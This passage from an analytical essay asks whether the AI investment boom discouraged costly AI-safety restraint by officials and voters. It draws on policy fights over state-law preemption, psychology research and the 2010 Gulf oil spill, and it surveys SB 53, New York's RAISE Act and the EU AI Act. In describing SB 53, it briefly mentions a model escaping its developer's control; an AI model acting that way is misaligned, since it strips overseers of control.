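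Lindblom's theory does not require officials to be sympathetic to the industry. An official may dislike AI companies, take no money from them and still fear the recession that might follow if they stopped building. As remedies for industry influence, Callander suggests giving authority over AI to an agency that Congress cannot easily pressure, or keeping the richest AI firms separate from those with many workers and a popular message. These measures would weaken lobbying but do much less about dependence, because the head of an independent agency could be just as afraid of causing a crash.

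Step 2 also depends on the kind of harm. Testers can discover before a model's release that it is good at breaking into computers, so officials can sometimes learn about a danger without waiting for the industry to grow. They can also act when the industry is very large, as Trump did with his June 2026 executive order after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed his administration.

### Pauses and the stock market

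In a 2026 interview with the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment who writes about AI politics, applied the argument to the most expensive restraint, an indefinite pause in AI development until researchers solve alignment. He said this would crash the stock market and derail the US economy. He conceded that this would not persuade anyone who thinks the alternative is human extinction, but he predicted that no politician would pass a policy that "crashes the stock market on their watch".

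Much of the argument depends on the words "on their watch". A crash would come at once and voters would know whom to blame, whereas the benefit of a pause would be avoiding a disaster that was perhaps many years away. Even a president who believed the warnings would have a reason to leave the decision to a successor.

This reason is stronger the worse the crash would be. Furman's model suggests a slowdown short of a recession, not the collapse Leicht describes. Still, politicians respond to the losses they expect, and a president who watches the stock market may fear a crash more than an economist would.

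Leicht exempted some restraints from his prediction. He thought a modest, coordinated slowdown could work, with companies moving some of their computing power from training new models to running existing ones. He also thought officials could already adopt useful safety policies without a public campaign. He expected limits on building data centers could attract a broad coalition of people who dislike AI for different reasons. This last point is a little awkward for his argument about pauses, because construction limits would reduce the same investment, though more gradually.

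The host, Jordan Schneider, suggested that 10 percent unemployment might make a pause thinkable. Leicht replied that voters would then want companies to stop replacing workers with AI, and that companies could obey such a rule while still training more powerful models internally. High unemployment might therefore overcome the fear of lost growth without restraining the development that safety researchers worry about.

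They also discussed some politicians' proposals that the government take ownership stakes in AI developers so that the public would share the profits. Leicht objected that public revenue would then depend on the success of a few companies, which would give officials a reason to favor those companies over their competitors. The same reasoning implies that restraining those companies would reduce public revenue.

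### What officials said about the cost

Unlike many claims about structural power, this one has some direct evidence, because officials talked openly about what the country stood to lose.

Trump barely mentioned AI during the 2024 campaign, according to *Trump is betting his presidency on AI. Can he sell it?* (Smith, 2025). The day after his inauguration, he stood beside OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to announce a $500 billion investment. An administration official told Smith that Trump's interest grew when he saw that AI companies could spend far more than the $5 billion or $10 billion a big car company might promise to invest. This is one unnamed person's account, but it describes the promise of investment changing a president's priorities, which is close to what Lindblom's theory predicts.

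Trump himself connected AI investment with regulation in a Truth Social post on November 18, 2025. He credited the investment with helping to make the US economy the "HOTTEST" in the world and said that overregulation by the states was "threatening to undermine this Growth Engine", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Trump Urges Congress to Block State-Level AI Regulation* (2025).

David Sacks, a technology investor who was then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, warned later that month that a reversal in AI investment would risk a recession. "We can't afford to go backwards," he wrote, according to Asianet Newsable. People took this as a hint that the government might bail out AI companies, which Sacks denied the next day. His warning is good evidence that he thought the economy depended on AI, but weaker evidence about regulation, because he was talking about a fall in investment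 from any cause.

Sacks was more explicit in May 2026, when he wrote that stopping progress in AI would now be "equivalent to halting the U.S. economy" (Bove 2026, *Trump's former AI czar says the quiet part out loud*). He said AI had supplied 75 percent of growth in the first quarter, roughly twice the share that remains after subtracting imports. He also wrote that polls might show AI to be unpopular, but that economic growth is popular. This is nearly Lindblom's theory turned into advice that politicians should ignore what voters say about the industry because voters will judge them on the economy.

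Sacks had left his post by then, so he was speaking as a private investor. His reported behavior in office is more useful evidence. Toward the end of his time there, he met technology executives and lawmakers and attacked efforts to slow AI for "all the damage that would do to our economic growth", according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Bove cites. An official was thus warning lawmakers, who could vote for restraint, that it would harm the economy. But he evidently thought they needed the warning, and structural power in its purest form is supposed to work without one.

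Democrats who said the same are harder to find. At an event held by Smith's publication, Semafor, Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, and Oklahoma's Republican governor, Kevin Stitt, both argued that data centers and the power plants to run them were an economic opportunity for their states. Smith also writes that leaders of both parties believed AI was supplying almost all of the country's growth. But a governor can want a data center and also want its owner to test its models, so Shapiro's and Stitt's remarks are better evidence that they wanted the investment than that they were reluctant to regulate.

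Other politicians seemed willing to give up some of the investment. *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'* (Bove, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who usually votes with the Democrats, called for a moratorium on data center construction in December 2025. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, asked for more limits on construction that month.

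### The fight over state AI laws

The longest public test of the growth argument was a dispute over preemption, meaning federal action that blocks or overrides state laws. Congress had passed no general law on AI safety, so preempting state laws would have removed rules without replacing them with federal ones.

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, floated the idea of a ban on state AI regulation at a hearing in May 2025. Republicans then added a ten-year ban to Trump's large tax and spending bill. They later changed it so that only states that held off regulating AI could get certain federal subsidies for broadband or AI infrastructure. Brown and O'Brien (2025), in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, report that supporters mainly argued that a patchwork of state laws would hold the industry back and make it harder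 for US companies to compete with China.

Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's former press secretary, led a majority of Republican governors in signing a letter against the ban. Parents whose children had died after online harms also asked senators to remove the ban. Axios (2025) reported that Republican senators who opposed it thought their states already had valuable AI rules and did not want to put popular internet grants at risk. To save the ban, Cruz negotiated a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee that would have spared some laws protecting children and musicians. Blackburn then withdrew from the deal and joined Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, in an amendment to remove the whole provision. The amendment passed 99 to 1 on July 1, with Cruz voting for it.

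The ban had a better chance than the margin suggests. Hours earlier it still seemed to have a chance of passing, and Cruz said the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stayed with it. Once the deal collapsed, its supporters gained nothing by voting for a ban that was going to fail. They also had a much larger bill to protect. Inside Privacy notes that the Senate later passed that bill by 51 to 50, with Vice President Vance breaking the tie, so Republican leaders could hardly risk losing a colleague's vote over AI.

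The vote was also a poor test of whether senators feared losing growth. The best-known figures on AI's share of growth appeared only later that summer and autumn, and the ban's supporters had talked more about compliance and China. The rules that senators defended would have cost the economy very little. Cantwell mentions robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. A senator could keep such laws and still refuse a pause. So the vote shows that AI's economic importance could not override popular, low-cost laws that Republican governors wanted to keep, as the research on quiet politics would predict. It is much weaker evidence of how senators would treat expensive limits on advanced models.

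Republicans tried again that winter, when the growth argument was much better known. In the "Growth Engine" post, Trump suggested putting a federal AI standard into the annual defense bill. Smith reports that Republican lawmakers were divided and eventually took preemption out of that bill too. This second defeat is better evidence against the growth argument than the first, because the president had made the argument himself and his party controlled Congress.

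Trump then acted alone, and on December 11 he signed the order published as the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A president can't cancel state laws by order, so he told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the "onerous" ones. States on the list would lose access to part of a federal broadband fund, although threats to broadband money had helped defeat the ban in July. He also told his advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would override state AI laws.

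The details of the order don't fit the growth explanation well. Trump did mention "trillions of dollars of investments", but he gave more space to the race with foreign adversaries, the burden of 50 sets of rules and the claim that states were forcing ideological bias into AI models. He targeted disclosure rules, which cost companies less than most other restraints. He told the Commerce Department to look for state laws that compel disclosure in ways that might violate the Constitution, and the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would replace the states' own. But he exempted most state laws on data center infrastructure from the planned legislation, along with those on child safety and on states' own use of AI. Much of the US share of the spending goes to construction, so a president who mainly wanted to protect growth would probably have overridden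 the data center laws first.

There are two possible replies. Trump may have exempted data centers because too many Republicans wanted local control over them, in which case he cared about growth but could not get his way. Companies may also have feared state rules on models more than state limits on construction. A developer that dislikes one state's building rules can build in another, but it can escape a rule that covers every model sold in a large state only by giving up customers there.

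The White House published its legislative framework in March 2026, returning the matter to Congress. In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a House draft that would override state laws for three years. Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that the draft would also write existing federal AI programs into law. A safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

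By September, Senate negotiators were discussing a deal that was much tougher on AI companies. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would also override state AI laws, but would give AI companies a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, and let the federal government block unsafe models. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) notes that this was one of dozens of AI bills before Congress at the time, and a draft doesn't commit senators to passing it. But in 2025 the ban's supporters had offered the states no federal safety rules in return. A year later, with AI supplying a larger share of growth, senators were considering letting the government stop a company from releasing its most valuable product.

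### Whether growth was the real reason

An official who says restraint would hurt growth may have decided against it for some other reason. Growth is a respectable public argument, and it appeals to people who don't care about the official's other motives. Trump and Sacks had at least three other possible motives.

Trump and Sacks both talked about China. In 2024, well before AI investment was adding much to growth, Trump told the YouTuber Logan Paul that AI was going to happen anyway and that the United States had to take the lead over China. Sacks told an audience at Davos in January 2026 that 1,200 state AI laws could make the country "lose the AI race". Leicht also thinks a pause would be a strategic mistake, because it would stop the US from advancing in a field where it leads while China built up its own chip industry.

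They also disliked regulation in general. Trump ordered his administration to remove barriers to the AI industry on January 23, 2025, three days after taking office. Finally, AI companies and their investors could help or harm politicians' campaigns, and Sacks was an investor himself.

These motives overlap, but they lead to different predictions:

| Motive | Restraints an official would resist most | When resistance should weaken |
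|---|---|---|
| Fear of losing investment | Expensive ones such as a pause | When the economy relies less on AI |
| Rivalry with China | Those that bind only US companies | When China accepts similar limits |
| Dislike of regulation | Nearly all, including disclosure rules | Only if the official's beliefs change |
| Industry money | Those that donors oppose | When donors disagree or change position |

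Dislike of regulation or pressure from companies would explain the December order better than fear of losing investment, because the order targeted rules that cost little and left limits on construction alone. They would also better explain the January 2025 order, since AI's measured contribution to growth in 2024 had been tiny. But Trump had announced the $500 billion investment two days before signing the January order, so he may already have been thinking about future growth.

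Comparing states is another possible test. If dependence made officials reluctant to regulate, California's should have been the most eager to give up their power over AI, because no other state was known to rely so heavily on tax from AI-related shares. Yet Cruz named California's governor, Gavin Newsom, among the people who "hated the moratorium". Arkansas, which had far less at stake, also opposed it. But a governor may defend a state's right to regulate and then use it sparingly, so it would be better to compare which rules each state rejected because of their cost.

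Decisions about chip exports can help show whether officials were motivated more by growth or by rivalry with China. An official who mainly feared China would keep the best American chips out of the country even if Nvidia's shares suffered, while one who mainly cared about the boom would let Nvidia sell them. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips, more powerful than those it had previously been allowed to export, to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. That suggests rivalry with China was not his overriding concern, although supporters of such sales argue that they keep China reliant on American technology.

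The growth explanation fits the events of 2026 poorly, because the government became more willing to act on AI risk while the economy became more dependent on AI. Lindblom's theory can explain part of this. Leicht says the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, became closely involved after banks frightened of AI-assisted hacking contacted his department. If so, officials were still protecting the economy, but the AI industry had become one of the threats to it.

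The most convincing evidence would come from a case in which the investment at risk disappeared and the other motives stayed the same. There is one outside AI, in the Netherlands. In 2017 Mark Rutte's coalition government announced that it would abolish a tax on dividends, at a cost of almost €2 billion, because multinationals might otherwise leave. The plan was very unpopular, and the government had to release internal memos about it that it had denied having. Rutte still defended the plan for a year. He gave it up in 2018, after Unilever dropped its plan to move its headquarters to Rotterdam and there was much less left to gain. Nothing similar had happened with AI by late 2026, since investment had kept rising the whole time officials were deciding what to do.

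## The case that dependence quietened voters

The economic explanation requires more assumptions about voters than about officials. An official who fears a recession can block a bill while privately believing every warning about AI. For the boom to have made voters less concerned, they had to know that the economy or their own savings depended on AI and believe that the restraints under discussion would hurt them. That belief then had to make them worry less about AI risk, or at least avoid thinking about it. The same belief could just as easily have left them worried about AI but opposed to restraining it.

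The evidence for this chain is uneven. By late 2025 newspapers were telling Americans that AI was holding up the economy, but that doesn't show how many readers took it in. There is good evidence from issues other than AI that people oppose a remedy that threatens the local economy. The weakest link is the last one, that people who dislike a remedy worry less about the danger. Two lines of psychological research bear on it.

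### Doubting a problem because of its solution

In *Solution Aversion*, Campbell and Kay (2014) argued that people tend to doubt that a problem exists, or is serious, when its best-known solution is unwelcome, even though the solution's appeal has no logical bearing on whether the problem is real. Troy Campbell, quoted in Duke Today's *Duke study sheds light on why conservatives, liberals disagree so vehemently* (2014), explained that "the cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem."

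In one of their experiments on climate change, Republicans and Democrats read a scientific forecast of how much the world would warm this century. Some also read about a remedy that relied on government regulation, such as a tax on carbon emissions, and others about one that relied on the free market, such as new green technology. Among Republicans, 55 percent accepted the forecast when the remedy was the free market, but only 22 percent did when it was regulation. The remedy made no difference to Democrats. A further study, on crime, found the same tendency on the other side of politics. Supporters of gun control were more skeptical about the problem when they disliked the proposed solution.

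This research fits the claim about voters best, because the unwelcome remedy changed what people believed about the danger itself. Reading about the remedy was enough to do this, since the participants hadn't paid any carbon tax. But Campbell and Kay attributed the result to a clash between the remedy and people's political values, and they did not threaten anyone's income. A voter who dislikes regulation on principle might doubt AI risk even in a country with no data centers. Applying this experiment to the investment boom requires assuming that the prospect of losing money affects people in the same way as a remedy that conflicts with their politics.

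The size of the effect is also doubtful. Changing the proposed remedy produced a gap of 33 percentage points, but later tests of climate messages have found much smaller effects. In *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), including both Campbell and Kay, first repeated studies of three highly cited messages with 3,216 people and found limited evidence that the messages persuaded anyone. They then tested the ten most-cited messages on 13,544 Americans. Six shifted several attitudes by 1 to 4 points, and the effects varied little between the parties. If solution aversion is real, its effect on belief in a danger is probably closer to those figures than to 33 points.

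Researchers could easily test this on AI by describing the danger to everyone in the same words, telling half of them that the remedy was a pause that would lower share prices and the other half that it was better engineering, and then asking how serious the danger was. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) uses a nationally representative US survey from 2023 to examine how people's views of the risk from advanced AI related to whom they trusted and which kinds of regulation they supported. Such a survey can show whether worried people want stricter rules, but not whether the cost of strict rules made anyone less worried. Few people outside finance would have had that cost in mind in 2023.

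### Looking away

People can also stop looking into a subject without changing their beliefs about it, which is close to the suppression of unpleasant thoughts that Downs described. Shepherd and Kay (2012) proposed an explanation in *On the Perpetuation of Ignorance*. When an issue seems too complicated to understand, people feel that they depend on the government to deal with it. Doubting something you depend on is uncomfortable, so they come to trust the government more. They then avoid information that might weaken that trust.

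They tested the steps separately. In one experiment, 46 students read either a plain or a jargon-filled description of a biofuel. They then rated how well various pictures, some of which showed one figure depending on another, captured the relationship between government and public. Those who read the jargon rated the pictures of dependence as more accurate (5.1 against 4.3 on a nine-point scale). They also trusted the government more to manage the fuel (5.4 against 4.5), although a harder task should, all else being equal, inspire less confidence. The statistics were consistent with the feeling of dependence partly explaining the greater trust.

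Shepherd and Kay studied whether people avoid information about problems they find complicated. They asked 163 Americans how complicated they found managing natural resources, then told some that the country had 240 years of recoverable oil left and others that it had only 40. To measure avoidance, they had participants rate statements such as "I would rather not know just how bad it is". Those who found the subject complicated were keener to avoid it, but the link was clear only among people told of the more pressing 40-year shortage. In a later study, with 197 Americans during the slow recovery from the 2008 recession, the researchers offered articles about the economy with cheerful, gloomy or neutral titles. They expected people who felt both affected and confused to avoid the gloomy and neutral ones, because either might reveal that the government didn't have things under control.

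These results are less solid than their neat sequence suggests. The first two samples had fewer than 50 students each, and several of the main findings only just reached the usual threshold of statistical significance. Such findings often don't hold up when someone repeats the study.

Even if the findings do hold up, these experiments studied dependence on the government that arose from confusion. Someone who can't follow the arguments about advanced AI may leave the matter to experts and officials and prefer not to hear more, with or without an investment boom. The boom adds something only if people come to trust AI companies more because they need them, as Shepherd and Kay's participants did with the government. That is possible, but it is a further assumption. Avoidance could explain why people rarely talked or read about AI risk, but it is weaker evidence that they would tell a pollster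 they weren't worried, because a person who would rather not know how bad things are presumably suspects that they are bad.

### Giving voters shares

It is hard to study whether owning shares changes people's politics, because people who buy shares differ from those who don't in wealth, education and much else. The best evidence comes from an experiment reported in *Valuing Peace* (Jha and Shayo, 2019), in which the researchers gave financial assets to Israeli voters before the March 2015 election and then tracked how they voted.

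About six weeks before the election, the researchers randomly assigned 1,345 Jewish Israeli voters to receive financial assets or to a control group. The assets were worth about $50 or $100 and tracked the prices of Israeli or Palestinian shares or stock indexes. Each week the participants decided whether to buy or sell part of their holdings, and had incentives to learn how the assets were doing. They received no political messages. They answered questions about politics in what looked like an unrelated survey, so they had no reason to give the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

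The Israeli left and right divide mainly over the conflict with the Palestinians, and receiving assets moved people toward the parties that favored peace talks. Jha and Shayo found that 36 percent of the control group supported the right and 25 percent supported the left. Among those who got assets, support for the right was 4 to 5 percentage points lower and support for the left was 4 to 6 points higher. The effect on voting intentions was still there a year later.

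Participants seem to have changed their votes because of what they learned rather than to protect their investment. They followed financial news more, knew more about how the market had done, and expected a peace agreement to be better for Israel's economy. Jha and Shayo describe this part of the analysis as exploratory, but learning fits the results better than self-interest does. Moves toward peace tend to raise share prices, which gave participants who still held their investment a reason to vote for peace. But some had to cash out before election day and had nothing left to protect, and the effect on them was at least as strong. Fifty dollars had almost as much effect as a hundred, and there was little sign that people changed their votes because they felt richer.

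If a $50 holding is enough to change votes, AI stocks could affect how people vote even though most American households own few shares. But the Israelis traded every week for up to seven weeks, and someone who rarely checks a retirement account may never learn what those traders learned.

The direction of the effect is a bigger difficulty. Following the market made Israelis more aware of the economic risks of a conflict, and more willing to accept painful concessions to reduce them. An American who follows AI shares might learn that a pause would be expensive and turn against it. They might also realise that an AI catastrophe would be terrible for the market and want more precautions. The experiment is good evidence that holding assets can change which policies people support, but not that it makes them worry less about the dangers those policies are meant to prevent.

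### Louisiana after the oil spill

The 2010 moratorium on deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico was fairly similar to the pause that some people want for AI. It temporarily halted a dangerous activity until companies met new safety requirements, and jobs on the Gulf Coast were at stake. On April 20 of that year, the Deepwater Horizon drilling platform exploded off Louisiana, killing 11 workers, and oil poured into the Gulf for about three months. The Obama administration announced a six-month moratorium on May 27. Oil interests won a court injunction against it in June. The administration imposed a narrower version in July and lifted it early, in October.

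Louisiana drew roughly $65 billion a year from offshore oil. Florida, which had fought offshore drilling for decades, earned about as much from tourism. Voters' views on drilling matched these economic interests. With oil washing up on Louisiana's shores, 79 percent of the state's voters still wanted to allow offshore drilling, according to Rasmussen Reports' *Louisiana Voters Strongly Support Offshore Drilling, Deepwater Drilling*. In Florida, support for more drilling fell from 66 to 42 percent in about six weeks, as HuffPost's *Support For Offshore Drilling Plummets In Florida* reported. Coastal northeastern North Carolina went from favoring drilling by 10 points to opposing it by 14, according to Public Policy Polling's *North Carolinians Now Oppose Oil Drilling*. Nationally, 50 percent favored more coastal drilling and 46 percent opposed it in Gallup's *Americans Divided on Increased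 Coastal Oil Drilling*.

Jensen reported in *Oil Drilling Support Nearly Unanimous in Louisiana* that by late August support for drilling had nearly recovered in other states and stood at 81 percent in Louisiana. Much of the reaction against drilling therefore wore off within months even where the local economy didn't depend on oil. Among Louisiana voters, 32 percent said the spill had made them more supportive of drilling and only 21 percent said less, whereas in June the two groups had been about equal. Some of that change came from the pollsters' switch to likely voters, who were more conservative, but some people may well have been defending the industry because the moratorium threatened it.

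All these polls asked about drilling, so they can't separate fear of a spill from dislike of the remedy. *In the Wake of the Spill* (Hamilton, Safford and Ulrich, 2012), a study by sociologists at the University of New Hampshire, comes closer to separating them. It used telephone interviews with about 2,000 people in two coastal parishes of Louisiana and three counties of the Florida Panhandle, conducted between late July and the end of September 2010. The two groups were almost identical in party, with 52 or 53 percent Republican in each, but their livelihoods differed greatly. In Terrebonne Parish, Louisiana, oil and gas directly accounted for about 17 percent of employees and 26 percent of pay.

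The spill had hurt Louisianans more than Floridians. In Ulrich's *The Social Impact of the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011), 44 percent of Louisianans reported major effects on their family's finances, compared with 26 percent of Floridians. Yet after Hamilton and colleagues accounted for party, income, oil jobs and other differences, the odds that a Louisianan favored the moratorium on drilling were 82 percent lower than a Floridian's. For example, if 60 percent of a group of Floridians favored it (odds of 1.5 to 1), the odds for otherwise similar Louisianans would be 0.27 to 1, which means only about 21 percent would have favored it.

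The survey also asked whether rising seas caused by climate change were a serious threat to the respondent or the community. Burning oil contributes to climate change, so people who depend on oil have a motive to say no. The figures below are odds ratios. A number above 1 means that the characteristic made the answer more likely, and below 1 less likely, with the other characteristics held constant.

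| Characteristic | Sees sea-level rise as a serious threat | Favors the drilling moratorium |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in Louisiana rather than Florida | 1.84 | 0.18 |
| Oil or gas job in the family | 1.11 (not significant) | 0.47 |
| Financial harm from the spill | 1.80 | 1.23 (not significant) |
| Each step from Democrat to independent to Republican | 0.65 | 0.52 |

Republicans were less likely to see rising seas as a threat and less likely to want the moratorium, as solution aversion predicts, though there are other possible reasons. Families with oil jobs also opposed the moratorium, but they were no less likely to see the threat. Louisianans as a group were more likely to see it, which makes sense because their land is lower and hurricanes had recently flooded it. If dependence on oil had dulled people's sense of danger, the effect should have appeared in these results, but it did not.

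The test is imperfect, because Hamilton and colleagues did not ask how much people feared another spill, and someone can worry about flooding without blaming oil. Other evidence from the coast supports the same conclusion. The National Center for Disaster Preparedness cites a survey by sociologists at Louisiana State University in which nearly 60 percent of 925 coastal Louisianans said the spill worried them almost constantly. Part of that worry must have been about work rather than pollution. Ulrich found that 39 percent of Louisianans said the spill's most serious result was damage to the environment and wildlife, compared with 54 percent of Floridians, and that Louisianans were more likely to name harm to the fishing or oil industries. Dependence may therefore have affected which harms people thought about most. But Louisianans were still worried, and most of them wanted drilling to continue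 anyway.

### From oil to AI

The Louisiana case supports only the narrower claim that people who live off an industry will oppose stopping it, even when they know it has just done them serious harm. Applied to AI, this predicts that voters who depend on the investment boom will tell pollsters that AI is dangerous and also oppose a pause. It does not predict that they will stop believing in the danger.

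The AI company heads who signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk are among the people with the most to lose from a halt to AI, and they went on building more powerful models. They are not typical of people who own AI shares, but they show that someone can have a very large stake in AI and still say publicly that it might kill everyone.

Even the narrower effect should be weaker for AI, because few Americans depend on AI the way Terrebonne Parish depends on oil. About one in six workers there had a job directly linked to oil and gas. Furman's estimate of the jobs that the AI boom had added by late 2026, including those created by shareholders' extra spending, is equivalent to about 3 in every 1,000 workers. The two figures measure somewhat different things, but the gap is very large. Oil workers also know which industry pays them, unlike many of the people whose jobs came from shareholders'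 spending.

The gains from shares are larger, but they go mostly to the wealthiest tenth of households, who own most of the stock market. If the boom made those households 20 percentage points less likely to worry about AI risk and affected nobody else, the national figure would fall by only 2 points, too little for most polls to detect. Yet a 20-point shift would be bigger than any in the Israeli experiment. A change in wealthy people's views could still influence the government, since they give more money to politicians and officials hear from them more often, but it would not explain a change in the views of ordinary voters.

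The Louisiana figures provide a better argument for the claim about voters. After Hamilton and colleagues accounted for oil jobs, living in Louisiana still lowered support for the moratorium, and by more than having an oil job did. They attributed this to the way the whole coast had developed around oil and gas. A hardware store owner in an oil town, for example, doesn't work in oil but has many customers who do. Dependence can evidently affect people the industry doesn't employ, and a widespread belief that the whole country's economy depends on AI might do the same. However, Louisiana had welcomed oil since the early twentieth century, and its residents could see the industry around them. Americans had spent little more than a year reading, mostly in the business pages, that AI was propping up the economy.

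Louisianans were also judging a moratorium that the government had actually imposed. They knew which work had stopped and who had ordered it, and many probably knew someone whose job was at risk. Americans who thought about restraining AI had no such experience.

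## The objection that no costly AI-safety policy was enacted

The main objection to the economic explanation is that governments adopted no AI-safety policy with noticeable costs, so the public had no costs to become aware of. That conclusion is open to dispute, because people can fear a cost that nobody has imposed yet. Whether the premise is true depends on which rules existed and what they cost.

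A costly AI-safety policy here means a binding rule meant to reduce severe AI harm, at a cost ordinary people could notice in prices, jobs or savings. Companies' voluntary promises don't qualify because they aren't binding. Rules on deepfakes don't qualify because they address other harms, and neither do local limits on data centers, which residents usually want because of electricity bills or water. Most of the AI-safety rules that governments adopted don't qualify either, because they cost too little for anyone outside the regulated companies to notice.

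### Rules on disclosure and testing

Four measures came closest to a general policy on severe AI harm. They mostly apply to developers of the largest models, and legislators measured a model's size by the number of calculations, or operations, used to train it.

| Measure | Who must comply | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023 to January 2025) | Developers using more than 10^26 operations; owners of very large computing clusters | Report training plans, security and safety-test results to the federal government | $10,000 and a year in prison, under the Defense Production Act |
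| California's SB 53 (from January 2026) | Developers using more than 10^26 operations; most duties only if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework; report serious incidents | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Most duties apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework; report serious incidents | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
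| EU AI Act, general-purpose models (from August 2025) | All developers selling in the EU; extra duties above 10^25 operations | Document the model; for the largest, also test it, reduce risks and report incidents | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

President Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on military supply, to make companies report to the government. The order did not stop anyone from training or releasing a model. The Commerce Department proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have made the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Few models, if any, had crossed the reporting threshold by then, so the companies' costs must have been tiny, and no household could have noticed them.

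SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers risks that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, for example if a model helped someone make a biological weapon or escaped its developer's control. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces such risks. Every three months or so, it must also send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. Developers must report a critical incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. But each company largely writes its own rules. The state can fine a company for breaking them but does not decide how safe a model has to be before release.

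The official cost estimates cover the state's own spending. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, put the Justice Department's costs at about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, or about 5 cents per Californian. The estimate seems to describe an earlier version of the bill, in which incident reports would have gone to that department instead of the emergency services office. Planning a public computing cluster for researchers would cost another $2.5 million. The largest developers were already publishing safety frameworks and test results, so the extra work for them was probably small. The bill's sponsors called the burden on large companies "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing", though they had an interest in making the bill sound cheap, and business groups including the California Chamber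 of Commerce opposed it.

The fines are tiny compared with AI investment. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that five companies will make more than $800 billion in capital expenditures in 2026, or about $1.5 million a minute. SB 53's maximum fine equals about 40 seconds of that spending, and a hundred maximum fines would equal a little over an hour.

According to another analysis by the California Legislature, the changes made to the bill before passage included lowering the maximum penalty from $10 million and narrowing the incidents that companies had to report. A year earlier, Governor Newsom had vetoed a much stronger bill, SB 1047.

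New York weakened its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act after Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025. In a memorandum attached to the act, she objected that it would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had agreed on changes with legislators and signed them in March 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, these cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, so that a first violation can cost a company $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one $3 million instead of $30 million. The remaining duties, according to the law firm Davis Polk, are to file disclosures, publish risk management documents and report safety incidents. The law also lets a new office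 in the state's Department of Financial Services make further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so its cost could grow. But companies did not have to comply until January 2027.

Hochul cited vagueness, not lost investment, as her reason for the changes. They also aligned New York's rules with California's, so companies don't have to follow two different sets. Still, both states ended up with the kind of restraint that costs companies the least, and both reduced the penalties before any company had paid one.

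### The EU AI Act and its delays

The European Union's AI Act carries the only penalties in this group that could hurt a very large company. For a developer with $400 billion in annual revenue, a fine of 3 percent of revenue would be $12 billion. But a company can avoid the fine by following the rules, which costs far less. The European Commission also could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026, a year after their duties began.

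Those duties require every developer of a general-purpose model to document how it works, publish a summary of its training data and adopt a policy on copyright. Developers of the largest models must also test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply. Meta refused, complaining of legal uncertainty. The signatures suggest that most leading developers thought the cost was acceptable, and none of them stopped selling its models in Europe.

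The Act's more expensive provisions concern "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. When the Commission proposed the law in 2021, it estimated that compliance would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for a system worth €170,000, or about 4 percent, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to verify that the system complied. These provisions were to take effect in August 2026, but in July an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models.

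Even without the delay, the high-risk provisions would be a poor counterexample to the objection. They mainly address discrimination and unsafe products rather than the kind of catastrophe described in the 2023 warnings. The cost of complying might be noticeable to a European company but almost certainly not to an American household.

European consumers did notice that regulation delayed some AI products. Apple, for example, held back its AI features in the EU in 2024, but it blamed a law on competition between digital platforms, so the delay did not show Europeans the drawbacks of AI-safety rules.

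### Export controls on AI chips

Export controls are the hardest policy to reconcile with the objection. They restrict the equipment that companies need to train advanced AI, they are binding, and they have cost Nvidia billions of dollars. The United States introduced them in 2022 and later tightened them, as AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) recounts. Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips for China that stayed within the limits, including the H20.

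On April 9, 2025, the U.S. government told Nvidia it would also need a license to sell the H20 to China. This left the company with stock and orders it could no longer use. According to Fortune (2025), buyers elsewhere would choose a better chip, and selling the H20 at a large discount could have hurt sales of Nvidia's better products. Nvidia first expected to write off $5.5 billion, then salvaged about $1 billion by reusing materials.

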